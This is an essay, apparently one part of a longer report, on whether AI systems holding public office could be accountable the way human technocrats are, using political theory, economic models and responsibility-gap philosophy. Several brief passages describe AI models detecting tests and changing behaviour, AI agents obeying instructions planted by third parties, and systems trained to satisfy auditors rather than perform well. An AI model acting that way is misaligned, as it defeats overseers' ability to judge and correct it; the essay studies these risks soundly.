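# Whether AI Decision-Makers Lack the Accountability That Makes Human Technocrats Acceptable

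## What accountability means for unelected officials, and the argument that AI lacks it

Many people who hold public power in a democracy were never elected. Central bankers set interest rates, regulators decide how clean the air must be, and judges send people to prison. A technocrat is an unelected official who holds power because of their expertise. Voters cannot dismiss technocrats, and the usual defence of their power is that they are accountable in other ways: they are appointed by elected bodies, can be removed, can be held liable in court, live with the results of their decisions, and take the blame when things go wrong. Whether an AI system could properly hold such a post depends largely on whether the same defence could apply to it.

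On 16 September 2026 the US Federal Reserve raised its benchmark interest rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75 to 4 percent. Its rate-setting committee voted 12–0 for the rise, according to Financial Express' *Fed hikes rates by 25 bps*. A rise like this makes credit cards and other loans slightly more expensive, according to CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026). Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, then spoke to reporters for about half an hour and told them that "today was our decision". Suppose instead that an AI system with legal authority over the rate had received the same figures and made the same choice, and that over many years it did the job exactly as well as the committee. Borrowers would pay the same and prices would follow the same path, so anyone who still prefers the committee must have a reason other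 than its results.

*FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental system something like the machine in this comparison. Language-model agents play the members of the Fed's committee, taking in economic indicators, debating the options and voting. One version matched the real decision 93.75 percent of the time at the meetings of 2023 and 2024, which would be fifteen out of sixteen if the test covered every regular meeting. But predicting the committee's decisions is easier than replacing the committee, and a system that reproduced all of the Fed's mistakes would get a perfect score. If a model's training text ran past 2024, it might also have included the outcomes. Equal competence is therefore still an assumption, though no longer a far-fetched one.

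In theory, technocrats choose the policies for reaching goals that others set. In the technocracy described in Sætra (2020), *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, politicians or the people decide what a good society is, and experts have authority over the policies that lead there. Congress, for example, gave the Fed its goals of full employment and price stability and left the interest rate to the Fed. In practice, setting goals and choosing policies quickly become hard to separate. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, includes an example in the slides for his book, Tucker (2018), *Unelected Power*. The US Environmental Protection Agency must set limits on air pollution that leave an "adequate margin of safety", and the agency has to decide how much safety is adequate. Giving such a post to an AI system would therefore give it some political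 judgement as well as technical work.

### What accountability requires

"Accountable" has so many meanings in ordinary politics that it needs a definition before anyone can judge whether an official or a machine is accountable. Much of the literature uses the definition that the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens gives in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor owes an account. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a professional tribunal or a journalist.

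An agency that publishes all its documents is transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular body has to question it about them. Consulting the public before a decision does not count either, because accountability concerns past conduct. Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include sanctions. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even one that is never imposed, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He then broadens "sanction" to "consequences", which can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The consequences need not come from the body holding the official to account. An ombudsman, for example, can expose waste and leave parliament to act.

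An ordinary hearing shows how an actor, a forum and an obligation fit together. On 14 July 2026 Warsh appeared before the Financial Services Committee of the House of Representatives. A 1978 law requires the Fed chair to come before both chambers of Congress twice a year, present a report and answer questions (investingLive, 2026). *Semiannual Monetary Policy Report to the Congress* (Warsh, 2026) describes this duty as designed to keep the Fed accountable. Warsh told the members that the Fed had held its rate at 3.5 to 3.75 percent in June, that high inflation had burdened households, and that over long periods monetary policy largely determines inflation. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat from New York, asked whether he was ready for President Trump to demand rate cuts that the data did not justify. According to *Kevin Warsh won't say if the Fed is done raising rates* (Rugaber, 2026), Warsh promised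 to follow the law and the data, but he would not signal what the Fed might do next.

Judgement and consequences are harder to find in the hearing. Members could praise or scold the chair, but the committee could not dismiss him or reverse the June decision. Congress as a whole controls the law under which the Fed works, and Tucker gives the elected assembly the role of deciding whether to maintain, amend or repeal the regime. Bovens's definition is loose enough to count that power as a consequence, along with embarrassment on live video, so the hearing narrowly meets it.

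Another oddity is that Warsh had taken office on 22 May. In July he was answering for five years of high inflation, of which he had presided over less than two months, so he was largely explaining other people's decisions. Bovens notes that officials often leave before it becomes obvious that their ideas did not work, and that an outsider then struggles to establish who contributed what. A defender of AI officeholders could take some comfort from Warsh's case, because it suggests that the holder of a post can be held accountable for decisions that someone else made.

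### The five features

The defence of human technocrats rests less on hearings than on five features of the people who hold the posts.

Removability means that someone with authority can end the official's tenure. For technocrats, this power is often limited to for-cause removal, which requires a stated reason such as neglect of duty or malfeasance. Personal liability means that a court or tribunal can take away the official's money, professional standing or freedom for misconduct. Bovens mentions Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner who had to answer before a Belgian criminal court and the European Court of Justice after allegations of nepotism and corruption.

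Officials have a shared stake when the results of their decisions can affect their own money, reputation or daily life, as a cook does when eating from the same pot as the guests. Tucker emphasizes reputation. He argues that unelected policymakers work for professional and public esteem, whereas politicians work for re-election, and that esteem works as an incentive only in a society capable of giving it.

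Blame absorption means that after a failure there is an official whom the public can condemn, and who can apologise or resign. Bovens describes ministers and agency directors who take all the blame from outside the organisation and shield their staff from it. The blame does not always fall on the official in that role. The Korea Times' *'In our lane': Fed's Warsh defies Trump but still fighting for credibility* (2026) reported that Trump attributed the September rise to a "hostile board", although Warsh had voted for it and stood by it.

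The last feature is appointment by elected officials. In the United States, for example, the president nominates the Fed chair and the Senate confirms the choice, so voters indirectly influence interest rates.

The features on this list fit Bovens's definition unevenly. Removability and personal liability are consequences, and blame absorption combines a judgement with a consequence. A shared stake needs no forum, since an official who worries about her own mortgage may decide carefully without explaining anything to anyone. Appointment happens before there is any conduct to judge. No feature on the list covers answerability, the part of accountability that consists of giving reasons and replying to questions, which is what filled the July hearing. The omission matters for AI because answering questions is the one part of the relationship that a language model can at least imitate, however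 good or bad its answers are as explanations.

### Officeholders and tools

An AI officeholder holds decision-making authority in a public post, whereas an AI tool advises a human official, who decides. A system is an officeholder if its decisions take effect without a person accepting them first, whatever its job title. Albania has given an AI system the rank of minister, but the system's builder told WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025) that responsibility stays with the human who accepts its suggestions.

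In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges continue using COMPAS, a proprietary program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The court required written warnings about the program's limits and forbade judges to treat the score as the factor that determines a sentence (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). The judge still signs the sentence and answers for it on appeal. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues for a similar arrangement in bureaucracies generally. It holds that machine intelligence can support individual bureaucrats' judgement without replacing it, and that the bureaucracy keeps its democratic legitimacy as long as all the humans in it are answerable to elected officials.

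If that is right, the case against AI officeholders does not apply to most current uses of AI in government. It would apply only where officials had come to approve whatever the system produced, which would leave the system holding the power of the office.

### The argument

The worry about AI officeholders often appears as an image. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* describes a citizen who finds "no accountable face on the other side of the counter". Written out as an argument, it runs:

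1. Unelected power is acceptable only if the one who holds it is accountable in some way beyond producing good results.
2. Human technocrats are accountable in that way, through the five features.
3. AI systems lack the five features, and nothing can replace them.
4. Therefore AI officeholders are not acceptable.

Tucker gives a reason to believe premise 1. He argues that expertise alone cannot justify insulated power, because an independent body could publicly advise a politician who then decides. Likewise, if accuracy were the whole case for an AI central banker, an elected minister could make the decisions on its advice, and the system would not need to hold office. Sætra's defence of AI technocracy starts from a rival principle, that a society should implement whichever policies best serve its fundamental values. On its own, that principle leaves no room for premise 1. But his conclusion,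 which assumes AI abilities that he describes as hypothetical, holds only if humans keep control over society's direction and goals and if mechanisms for control and backup are in place. Those conditions seem to demand more than good results.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3 alone. Premise 2, the claim about humans, makes the contrast fair. If human technocrats turn out to be hard to remove, rarely liable and well sheltered from the consequences of their mistakes, they would fail the standard in premise 1 too. A defender of central banks and courts would then have to accept that result or settle for a lower standard, which some arrangement around an AI system might also meet.

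Premise 3 makes two claims. The first is that AI systems lack the features. This seems too strong if read literally, since an agency can switch a system off and a parliament can vote to install one. AI systems more plausibly lack liability, a stake in the outcome and the capacity to bear blame. The second claim is that the missing features have no functional equivalent, meaning no other arrangement does the same job. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, accepts much of the first claim, writing that too often people cannot question today's AI, let alone sanction it. But he thinks accountability can run through a responsible party, such as the developer or operator. A forum questions that party, judges what the system did and imposes sanctions that lead to changes in the system. Bovens would recognise this approach, because courts already hold whole organisations to account when they cannot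 tell which official did what.

Rost sees reason for doubt because oversight requires someone who can evaluate the system. Some recent models detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and full access to their inner workings does not solve this problem. His evidence is limited to one analyst's ratings of six governance arrangements, which he offers as hypotheses. If he is right, though, a company might be willing to answer to a parliamentary committee but unable to explain its own system. This could create an accountability gap, in which a decision harms people and no one can be made to answer for it. Some philosophers go further and argue that no one is even morally responsible for certain acts of autonomous machines, a claim known as the responsibility gap.

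"Acceptable" can mean that people do accept something or that they ought to. The public may tolerate a bad arrangement or reject a good one, so the argument needs examining in both senses.

The evidence differs for each premise. Political theory and economic models of officials' incentives address whether unelected power needs accountability beyond results, while surveys can show whether citizens care about anything except the outcome. Legal and historical records of appointments and dismissals test how accountable human technocrats really are, as do public inquiries into failed automated government schemes, which establish who, if anyone, faced consequences. Whether machines lack the five features is partly a philosophical question, but experiments on blame and punishment and reports on AI systems with official posts are also relevant. Proposals in law and institutional design bear on the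 remaining claim, that nothing could replace what is missing.

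## Political theory and economic models of why officials are held to account

People hold officials to account for at least four reasons: to deter misconduct, to select good officials, to correct mistakes, and to give citizens grounds for accepting the power of officials they did not elect. Each of the five features serves some of these purposes, and an AI system that lacks a feature might still serve the same purposes in another way.

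Removability serves several purposes. A regulator who fears dismissal may turn down a bribe, and if she takes it, dismissal removes her from office and lets a successor undo the damage. Personal liability works mostly as a deterrent, although a court can also order compensation for victims. A shared stake in the outcome gives an official a private reason to get a decision right even when nobody is watching. Appointment by an elected body selects officials and connects their authority to the voters. When an official takes the blame for a bad decision, it is too late to improve that decision, but the public may find it easier to keep trusting the institution once she has left.

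In Tucker's view, that trust sustains a system of government through its inevitable policy failures. Voters can throw out a government without losing faith in democracy, but they cannot vote out a central banker. Unelected power can therefore slowly erode trust in government unless it rests on principles the public understands. According to *Delegating power to the governors* (2018), OMFIF's review of his book, he wants unelected officials as well as politicians to accept criticism and take responsibility when things go wrong.

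Politicians also benefit when someone else takes the blame. The economists Alesina and Tabellini, who modelled why politicians delegate some tasks and keep others, note that monetary policy is risky and that independent central banks often serve as scapegoats when it disappoints. Fox and Jordan's *Delegation and accountability* identifies conditions under which delegating to an expert gives legislators plausible deniability with voters. A minister could blame an AI system in the same way. Technocrats who absorb blame can therefore weaken the accountability of elected politicians, so it is odd to demand this of every technocrat.

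### Threatening officials or choosing them well

Much of the everyday case for accountability rests on the sanction model, in which an official behaves if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from misbehaving. The expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the cost of the punishment. If a favour to a company is worth $100,000 to a regulator, and she has a 20 percent chance of getting caught, the punishment must cost her more than $500,000 to deter her. Dismissal, damages and disgrace can all count towards that amount.

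The model works only if someone can detect the misconduct and the official minds the punishment. It is unclear whether an AI system minds anything. But its developer minds losing money, so a sanction on the developer could still change what the system does.

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge proposes a different approach, the selection model, in which the public chooses people whose aims already match its own and then monitors them lightly. *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins* (Mansbridge 2005) gives two conditions for it. The official must already want to act much as the public wishes, for reasons other than the threat of punishment. Whoever chooses the official must also have good information about those reasons, or about a pattern of past conduct that reveals them. When both conditions hold, effort spent on choosing well achieves more than effort spent on supervision.

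Mansbridge calls officials who keep to a direction of their own "gyroscopic". In her view, civil servants in Britain and Scandinavia are mostly honest and competent, and a democracy may reasonably leave them to work with little monitoring. Citizens and interest groups can report wrongdoing they come across, and colleagues who care about their profession's standards can police one another. She keeps a modest role for sanctions, since a system built on integrity could break down without any. She also wants officials to explain their decisions and to hear back from the people affected. Her model relies heavily on appointment and answerability, and much less on dismissal or liability.

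According to *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (Mansbridge 2008), the selection model works best when officials face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and must act flexibly. Central banking fits that description well. The public therefore depends most on its initial choice of official in posts where a bad choice is hard to detect.

### Two economic models that favour insulation

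Economists have asked when a society should shield officials from voters. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) models an official who chooses between two actions in each of two periods. Voters believe one action is more likely to be right for the public. The official knows which one is right, but she may not share the public's aims, in which case she prefers the other. She wants to leave a legacy by taking the action she prefers, and she also likes holding office.

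Write *c* for the chance that the popular action is right and *p* for the chance that an official shares the public's aims. The public gains one point for each right decision. If voters learn nothing about the first decision before the second, the expected totals are:

- 2*c* if the public decides both times
- 2*p* if an insulated official, whom Maskin and Tirole call a "judge", decides both times
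- *c* + *p* if an elected official decides and cares more about another term than about getting her way now
- *p*[1 + *p* + 2*c*(1 − *p*)] if an elected official decides and cares more about getting her way now

An elected official who is keen to stay in office chooses the popular action in the first period whether or not it is right. Voters learn nothing about her aims from that choice, and after re-election she does as she likes. Her total always lies between the public's and the judge's, so one of those two arrangements always does at least as well. Voters do learn something from the choice of an official who cares more about her legacy, and they can replace her if it looks suspicious. With *c* at 0.6 and *p* at 0.7, the public scores 1.2, the judge 1.4, the keen politician 1.3 and the legacy-minded politician about 1.44. Elections have only a small advantage over insulation in this example,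 and only when politicians care more about their legacy than about staying in office.

With quick feedback, the official makes the right decision whatever her aims, provided voters are likely enough to learn whether her first decision was right and she wants another term badly enough. The total then rises to 1 + *p*, or 1.7 with the same numbers. Maskin and Tirole therefore favour insulated officials when the public is poorly informed, when the right answer is hard to find and when feedback is slow. They also favour them when the majority is likely to do serious harm to a minority. But they would give insulated officials less discretion than elected ones, and leave the most important decisions to elected officials or the voters themselves.

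The model also helps explain why having experts advise an elected politician, the alternative Tucker raises, may not be enough. Maskin and Tirole's politician already knows the right answer and chooses the popular one anyway. Publishing expert advice might persuade voters, which would raise *c*. Otherwise, she still has an incentive to please them, which is the reason for insulation.

Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007), reach a similar recommendation from a different view of officials. In their model a policy's outcome depends on the policymaker's ability and effort, plus luck, and the public sees only the outcome. A politician works hard enough to clear the threshold for re-election. A senior bureaucrat, such as a central bank governor, wants to appear as able as possible, because of future jobs or out of pride. Ability and luck both vary, and the strength of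 each one's incentive to work a little harder is:

- *A* / (*A* + *L*) for the bureaucrat
- 1 / √(2π(*A* + *L*)) for the politician

Here *A* is the variance of ability among possible policymakers and *L* is the variance of luck. Suppose *L* is 0.25. When candidates have similar ability, with *A* at 0.05, the bureaucrat's incentive is about 0.17 and the politician's 0.73. When their ability differs widely, with *A* at 1, the figures are 0.80 and 0.36. In a difficult job, where ability varies more, a good result is stronger evidence of ability, so a bureaucrat who wants to look able tries harder. The politician has less reason to try because the election depends more on talent, which she cannot change. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that bureaucrats suit technical tasks where ability matters more than effort or where people are unsure who has that ability.

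Both papers recommend shielding some officials from voters, but they rely on different protections in place of elections. Maskin and Tirole's judge answers to no one, and the public depends entirely on her aims. Alesina and Tabellini leave such aims out of their model and rely on the bureaucrat's concern for her reputation, which her professional peers can damage. In either model, an official with neither the right aims nor a reputation to protect would have no reason to do well.

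Alesina and Tabellini's model applies only partly to AI. It relies on reputation to motivate officials because people find effort unpleasant, and a machine may not need a career to make it work hard. They add that the model can equally describe an official who is tempted to take benefits for herself, and a machine with the wrong aims would pose a similar problem. They also explain that society cannot simply pay officials for results because public policy has many goals, most of which are hard to measure or write into an enforceable contract, though New Zealand's contract with its central bank governor came close to doing so. Anyone who tried to write down the objective of an AI officeholder would face the same difficulty.

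Neither paper treats accountability as valuable in itself. In their models, the public's welfare depends only on decisions and their outcomes, so the models do not support the premise that unelected power needs accountability beyond good results. Someone who judged officials only by these models could accept a wholly unaccountable AI officeholder if *p* were high enough.

### How high *p* would have to be

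An invented example, far simpler than any real post, shows what "high enough" might mean. The public's favoured action is right 60 percent of the time. An insulated official sees the truth 90 percent of the time. If the official shares the public's aims, which has probability *p*, the official makes the right decision 90 percent of the time. Otherwise the official wants the wrong action and makes the right decision only by mistake, 10 percent of the time. The overall chance of a right decision is:

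0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

Insulation wins when this exceeds 0.6, so when *p* exceeds 0.625. Changing one assumption at a time moves the threshold a good deal.

| Assumption | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.625 |
| The official sees the truth 99 percent of the time | 0.60 |
| The public's favoured action is right 80 percent of the time | 0.875 |
| An official with different aims wants the wrong action only half the time | 0.25 |
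| A deliberately wrong decision does five times the harm of an honest mistake | 0.93 |

Greater accuracy hardly lowers the threshold. When *p* is one half it makes no difference, and below one half a more accurate official does worse, because she more reliably takes the wrong action. An AI system that was much better than any central banker at reading the economy would therefore still need the right aims. The last row matters most for powerful posts, because if a system with bad aims could do far more damage than ordinary error does, a fairly good chance that its aims are sound would not be enough.

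Senators can estimate *p* for a human nominee from the nominee's career. They can read decades of speeches and votes, ask former colleagues, and draw on their own experience of what people tend to want. This evidence is not very reliable, but people know how to use it.

For an AI system, *p* would have to rest on the goals its developer trained into it, its behaviour in tests, and its record in less powerful roles. Some of this evidence could be better than anything available about a person. A government could test a system on thousands of past cases before giving it any authority, which no nominee would have time for. But Mansbridge's condition about good information is hard to meet. Past conduct reveals someone's aims only if they were not behaving well to impress the examiner, and Rost notes that some recent models detect tests and change their behaviour. People do this too, but it is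 hard to keep up for thirty years. A record of accurate predictions does not help much either. FedSight AI's match with the Fed's decisions is evidence of competence, but a system with any aims could have produced it.

An AI system's record may also become less useful when the developer replaces the system, because it is only indirect evidence about the new version. A government that put copies of one system in many posts would also expose all of them to a single bad choice. Maskin and Tirole identify a similar risk with human officials. They show that, setting aside the cost of changeovers, voters who dislike risk do better with two officials in succession than with one for both periods, because a single bad choice cannot then spoil both decisions.

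### Tucker's conditions for delegation

Tucker does not make insulation depend on a calculation of this kind. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his list of conditions. A democracy should hand a task to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if:

1. legislators can specify the goal
2. society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost
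3. government has trouble committing itself credibly to a settled policy
4. the policy instruments are likely to work, and a community of experts exists outside the agency
5. the agency will not have to make big choices about distribution, society's values or the balance of political power
6. the legislature can oversee the agency and judge whether the whole arrangement is working
7. society can bestow the esteem that helps to bind officials to the goal

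Commitment is a central problem. A government that has promised low inflation may be tempted to cut interest rates before an election, and people who expect this will not believe the promise. An official who does not face election can keep the promise more easily.

Most of these conditions concern the task or the institutions around it, so they apply equally whether a human or an AI holds the post. Some human agencies fail them, such as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is Tucker's example of excessive delegation. The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* criticizes the agency's vague objectives and how much power its single policymaker holds. Both faults would remain if a machine replaced that policymaker.

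Unlike the other conditions, the one about esteem concerns the officeholder. In a Cato Institute article, Tucker complains that economists who recommend rules assume that someone will stick to them. His explanation, which he finds implicit in Alesina and Tabellini's work, is that officials will keep to their mandate if they care more about esteem than about short-term popularity, their next job or their own idea of the public good.

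An AI system presumably has no next job to consider, and it need not care about popularity unless its training has taught it to please people. Esteem would therefore be less needed as a check on those motives. But an AI system might still act on its own idea of the public good, or on something that looks like one. Tucker's remedy for that in human officials depends on their wanting to be admired, and his list includes nothing that would hold a machine to its mandate instead.

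Commitment would also be harder to secure than it first appears. Tucker gives officials job security and long, staggered terms, and wants more than one elected politician to have a say in appointing them, so that a government cannot get the policy it wants by replacing officials. If ministers could retrain an AI central banker whenever they disliked its decisions, its promise of low inflation would be no more credible than theirs. But making it hard to change would also make its mistakes hard to correct. Human central banks face the same conflict, though ministers cannot change a governor's preferences overnight.

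Other parts of the scheme look easier to transfer. In the Cato Institute article, Tucker divides accountability in two: the agency answers to the legislature for how it has done its job, and legislators answer to the people for having set up the arrangement. Legislators would still answer to the people if a machine did the agency's work. Tucker doubts that legislators could explain to voters the economic quantities in a formula for setting interest rates, but he thinks they could explain why low and stable inflation is good. An inflation target is as easy to explain when a machine pursues it. But Tucker also expects policymakers to give reasons for particular decisions, and a machine's reasons may be much harder to explain.

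Tucker and the economists disagree over the condition about distribution. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, a politician who divides a cake among three voters needs only two of them, so she gives the third nothing. Voters who did not know which of them would be left out would prefer a bureaucrat instructed to divide it equally. Alesina and Tabellini report that an independent commission in India distributed money among the states more consistently with stated aims of fairness than a second commission that included politicians. On this view, a human or machine official who reliably followed instructions to be fair would be a good choice for distributing public money. Tucker would still leave the decision to elected politicians, because deciding what counts as a fair share is itself a political choice. His objection seems right where people disagree about fairness, but weaker where legislators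 have already set the formula.

### When accountability does harm

Some critics, including the philosopher Onora O'Neill in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, argue that demands for accountability can make officials worse at their jobs. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002) begins with Confucius's advice that a ruler in difficulty should give up weapons first, then food, and trust last. According to the summary in Psych Safety's *A Question of Trust*, she mainly argues that systems for demonstrating accountability lead people to perform it. On this view, checklists, audits and league tables look like openness but make it harder to give an honest account. Warsh's guarded answers at the July hearing showed some of this effect.

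Mansbridge argues that tight control might backfire by weakening people's interest in their work. She cites an experiment in which people solved puzzles over three sessions, and some were paid for each puzzle in the second session only. In the third session, with the experimenter out of the room, those people solved fewer puzzles than people who had never been paid. The pay seemed to have displaced their interest in the puzzles. She expects constant reporting to superiors to have the same effect on civil servants, and adds that creating a paper trail also takes time. Running an agency is very different from solving puzzles in a laboratory, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in government.

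Mansbridge's argument applies only to people who already want to do good work. Close supervision may be justified where officials are corrupt or incompetent. Her argument therefore supports light monitoring when *p* is high, but gives little support for it when an official's aims are uncertain, as they usually are with an AI system.

There is also no obvious reason to think a machine loses interest in its work when auditors watch it. A government could perhaps monitor an AI officeholder far more closely than it could decently monitor a person. But the worry that audits encourage performances still applies to AI. If a developer trains a system until its records satisfy the auditors, it may get better at producing satisfactory records without getting better at the job. More reporting would then make the system look safer while giving the legislature little information about it.

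Maskin and Tirole point out that measuring an official's performance is useful only if the official is accountable, since voters can do nothing with bad news about a judge they cannot remove. Similarly, an audit of an AI officeholder would be useless unless someone had the power to act on it.

### Which features the theories need

Appointment comes closest to being essential, though the theories mostly depend on what it is supposed to provide, a good reason to trust the official's aims. Maskin and Tirole's model draws officials at random from a pool, with no appointing body, and insulating them still works better if the pool is good enough. Tucker also sees a risk in appointment, since politicians could use it to shape policy, and he wants the law to set a specific objective to limit this. A parliament could vote to install an AI system, but the vote would not raise *p* unless members had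 some way of judging the system's aims.

Under these theories, officials need not be as easy to remove as the popular defence of technocrats suggests. In Maskin and Tirole's model, a judge keeps her post whatever she does, and Tucker deliberately protects individual officials from dismissal. But he insists that the legislature be able to amend or repeal the whole arrangement, and it could keep that power over an AI officeholder too.

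Personal liability is the easiest feature to replace. Neither economic model includes it, and it is not one of Tucker's seven conditions. In the sanction model it is one of several penalties, and a penalty on a developer or agency might serve the same purpose.

None of these writers requires officials to have a personal financial stake in their policies, as a central banker with a mortgage does. But reputation is the bureaucrat's only motive in Alesina and Tabellini's model, and Tucker makes esteem a condition of delegating at all. For them, concern for reputation is close to essential in a human official with a secure job. Maskin and Tirole can do without it only by relying on the official's good aims. An AI system with no concern for its reputation would have to meet that more demanding standard, or have someone else's reputation tied to its conduct.

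Neither model of when insulation serves the public includes a role for blame absorption. The argument for it comes from Tucker's concern with legitimacy and requires someone to take responsibility after a failure, who could be a human overseeing the system. Answerability is harder to give up, because Mansbridge relies on it once she has loosened the sanctions, and Tucker's legislators cannot decide whether to keep an arrangement if nobody can explain its decisions to them.

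## Philosophical arguments about whether an AI can be held to account

Most substitutes for the five features require a person or an organisation to answer for the machine. For example, a minister could take the blame for an AI regulator's mistakes, and the developer could pay damages. Some philosophers object that this would be unfair to both, because nobody can predict what a learning machine will do.

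Suppose a parliament puts an AI system in charge of supervising banks, and the system orders a sound bank to close. Its 300 employees lose their jobs. The developer trained the system carefully, the minister followed the law when she installed it, and neither expected it to close this bank.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from how people treat ordinary machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, the operator is responsible for what she does with it. If the brakes fail without warning, she is not responsible, because she did not have enough control. Matthias, a programmer who became a philosopher, thinks learning machines upset this arrangement:

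1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A learning machine changes with experience, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict its behaviour, even in principle.
3. Neither of them is therefore responsible for the harm it does.
4. Traditional ideas of responsibility offer nobody else.

Society could avoid the problem by refusing to use such machines, but Matthias considers that unrealistic.

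In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous weapon that commits what would normally count as a war crime, and considers who could be held responsible. The programmers built it to make its own choices, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer ordered its use, but the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame her for its decisions. Nobody can punish the machine itself unless it can suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for wrongful deaths, so he concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

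*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It points out that even the user who instructs an agent may be unable to predict what it does, since the agent may make errors or obey instructions that a third party has planted in the material it reads. An AI bank regulator would be exposed to this kind of tampering because banks would supply much of what it reads.

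Matthias uses "predict" too loosely in his first two steps. The minister cannot predict which sound bank the system will close, but she may know roughly how often it makes this mistake. If tests show that it wrongly closes one in every 200 banks it examines, she should expect about five wrongful closures when she gives it 1,000 banks. She is responsible for accepting that risk, as a drug company is responsible for selling a medicine that it knows will harm a few patients it cannot identify.

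The argument is more convincing when no reasonable test would have revealed the failure, because then everyone may have taken proper care and nobody deserves blame. The same happens with human regulators when a careful official misjudges a bank on the evidence she had. The difference is that a parliamentary committee can ask her to explain her reasoning.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps. A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame, and a moral accountability gap exists when the people involved cannot explain what happened. A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get an explanation from public bodies. An active responsibility gap exists when the people who build or use a system do too little to prevent harm. Matthias's argument mainly concerns culpability, whereas the defence of technocrats depends more on public accountability.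 A minister who did nothing wrong can still explain the closure to parliament, and her department can still compensate the employees.

### Whether the humans remain responsible

Some philosophers reply that the humans are responsible. Johannes Himmelreich, writing about killer robots, argues that a commander does have control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. She can be responsible because she is in command, just as a commander of human soldiers can be responsible without being able to predict everything her troops will do.

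Himmelreich's reply works well when a minister can overrule the AI regulator. It works less well for an independent agency, because Tucker wants to keep politicians out of individual decisions, and a minister who may not interfere in them is not in command. The more an AI system's post resembles a central banker's, the harder it is to find anyone the reply would make responsible. Parliament would still answer for creating the post, but that is different from answering for the closure of a particular bank.

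*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that a machine that genuinely makes decisions is responsible for them, and that humans are responsible if it doesn't. But a dog chooses which way to run and is not responsible for the accident it causes. Like the dog, an AI system could plausibly make decisions without being responsible for them, and the law might treat it as it treats a dog, whose owner can be held liable.

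Daniel Tigard argues that there is no gap, because blame is only one part of responsibility. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), which surveys this debate, describes his approach as corrective and forward-looking. In the bank case, someone would have a duty to reopen the bank if possible and get the fault repaired. That may satisfy a depositor, but an employee who wants to know why she lost her job also needs an explanation of what happened.

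*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) notes that researchers also use the term "responsibility gap" for decisions made without machines, when a group is responsible for an outcome but no individual member is. A well-known example is the discursive dilemma. Three human regulators, for instance, might have to apply a law that lets them close a bank only if it is both short of capital and badly managed.

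| | Short of capital? | Badly managed? | Close the bank? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regulator B | Yes | No | No |
| Regulator C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on each legal question separately, it closes the bank, although two of its three members, B and C, think the bank should stay open. Each of them can truthfully say that they opposed closure. *Higher-Order Responsibility* reports Braham and van Hees's result that, in settings like this one, a procedure that leaves no gap in responsibility and does not fragment it must let one person decide. An AI officeholder would also be a single decision-maker, but that helps only if it can bear responsibility.

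Democracies accept committees despite this problem, so an occasional gap in accountability cannot be enough to rule out a decision-maker. Democracies can still question B and C about their votes, and the panel as a whole can answer in court. *The Accountability Horizon* makes the much stronger claim that accountability in groups of humans and AI agents is provably impossible under certain formal conditions. If the proof is right, governments have a reason to avoid those conditions, but it does not show that every agency using AI will meet them.

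Some accountability gaps exist because powerful people prefer them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned of this in the 1990s, according to *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*. She described software built by too many people for anyone to be clearly in charge, bugs used as excuses, people who blamed the computer, and developers who refused to be held to account. These problems can arise without machine learning. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. Governments can do more about that kind of power than about a gap that is impossible in principle to close.

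### Blame without a wrongdoer

Even if a minister explains everything and pays compensation, people may still want someone to be punished. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that machines would create a "retribution gap". When someone does serious harm, people look for a culpable wrongdoer who deserves to suffer for it. They will keep looking as machines cause more of the harm, but a machine is not a suitable target and its makers often did nothing that deserves punishment. Danaher worried that people would punish scapegoats or lose confidence in the law.

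Replacing a human regulator with an AI creates a gap in accountability in fewer cases than it first appears. An honest mistake by a human regulator also leaves nobody who deserves punishment, and if a bank tampered with an AI regulator, the bank is the wrongdoer. The gap arises when an AI does something that would be corrupt in a person, such as favouring banks that buy its developer's software, although no human intended it. A human regulator who did that would go to prison, but with the AI the public would see an apparent crime and have nobody to punish for it.

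Philosophers disagree about whether that would be a loss. Anyone who thinks punishment serves only to prevent harm can be content if the fault is repaired and the victims are compensated. Danaher saw the gap as a possible opening for people who want to move away from retribution. But public trust in institutions may depend on blame whether or not retribution is justified, which is why blame absorption is one of the five features.

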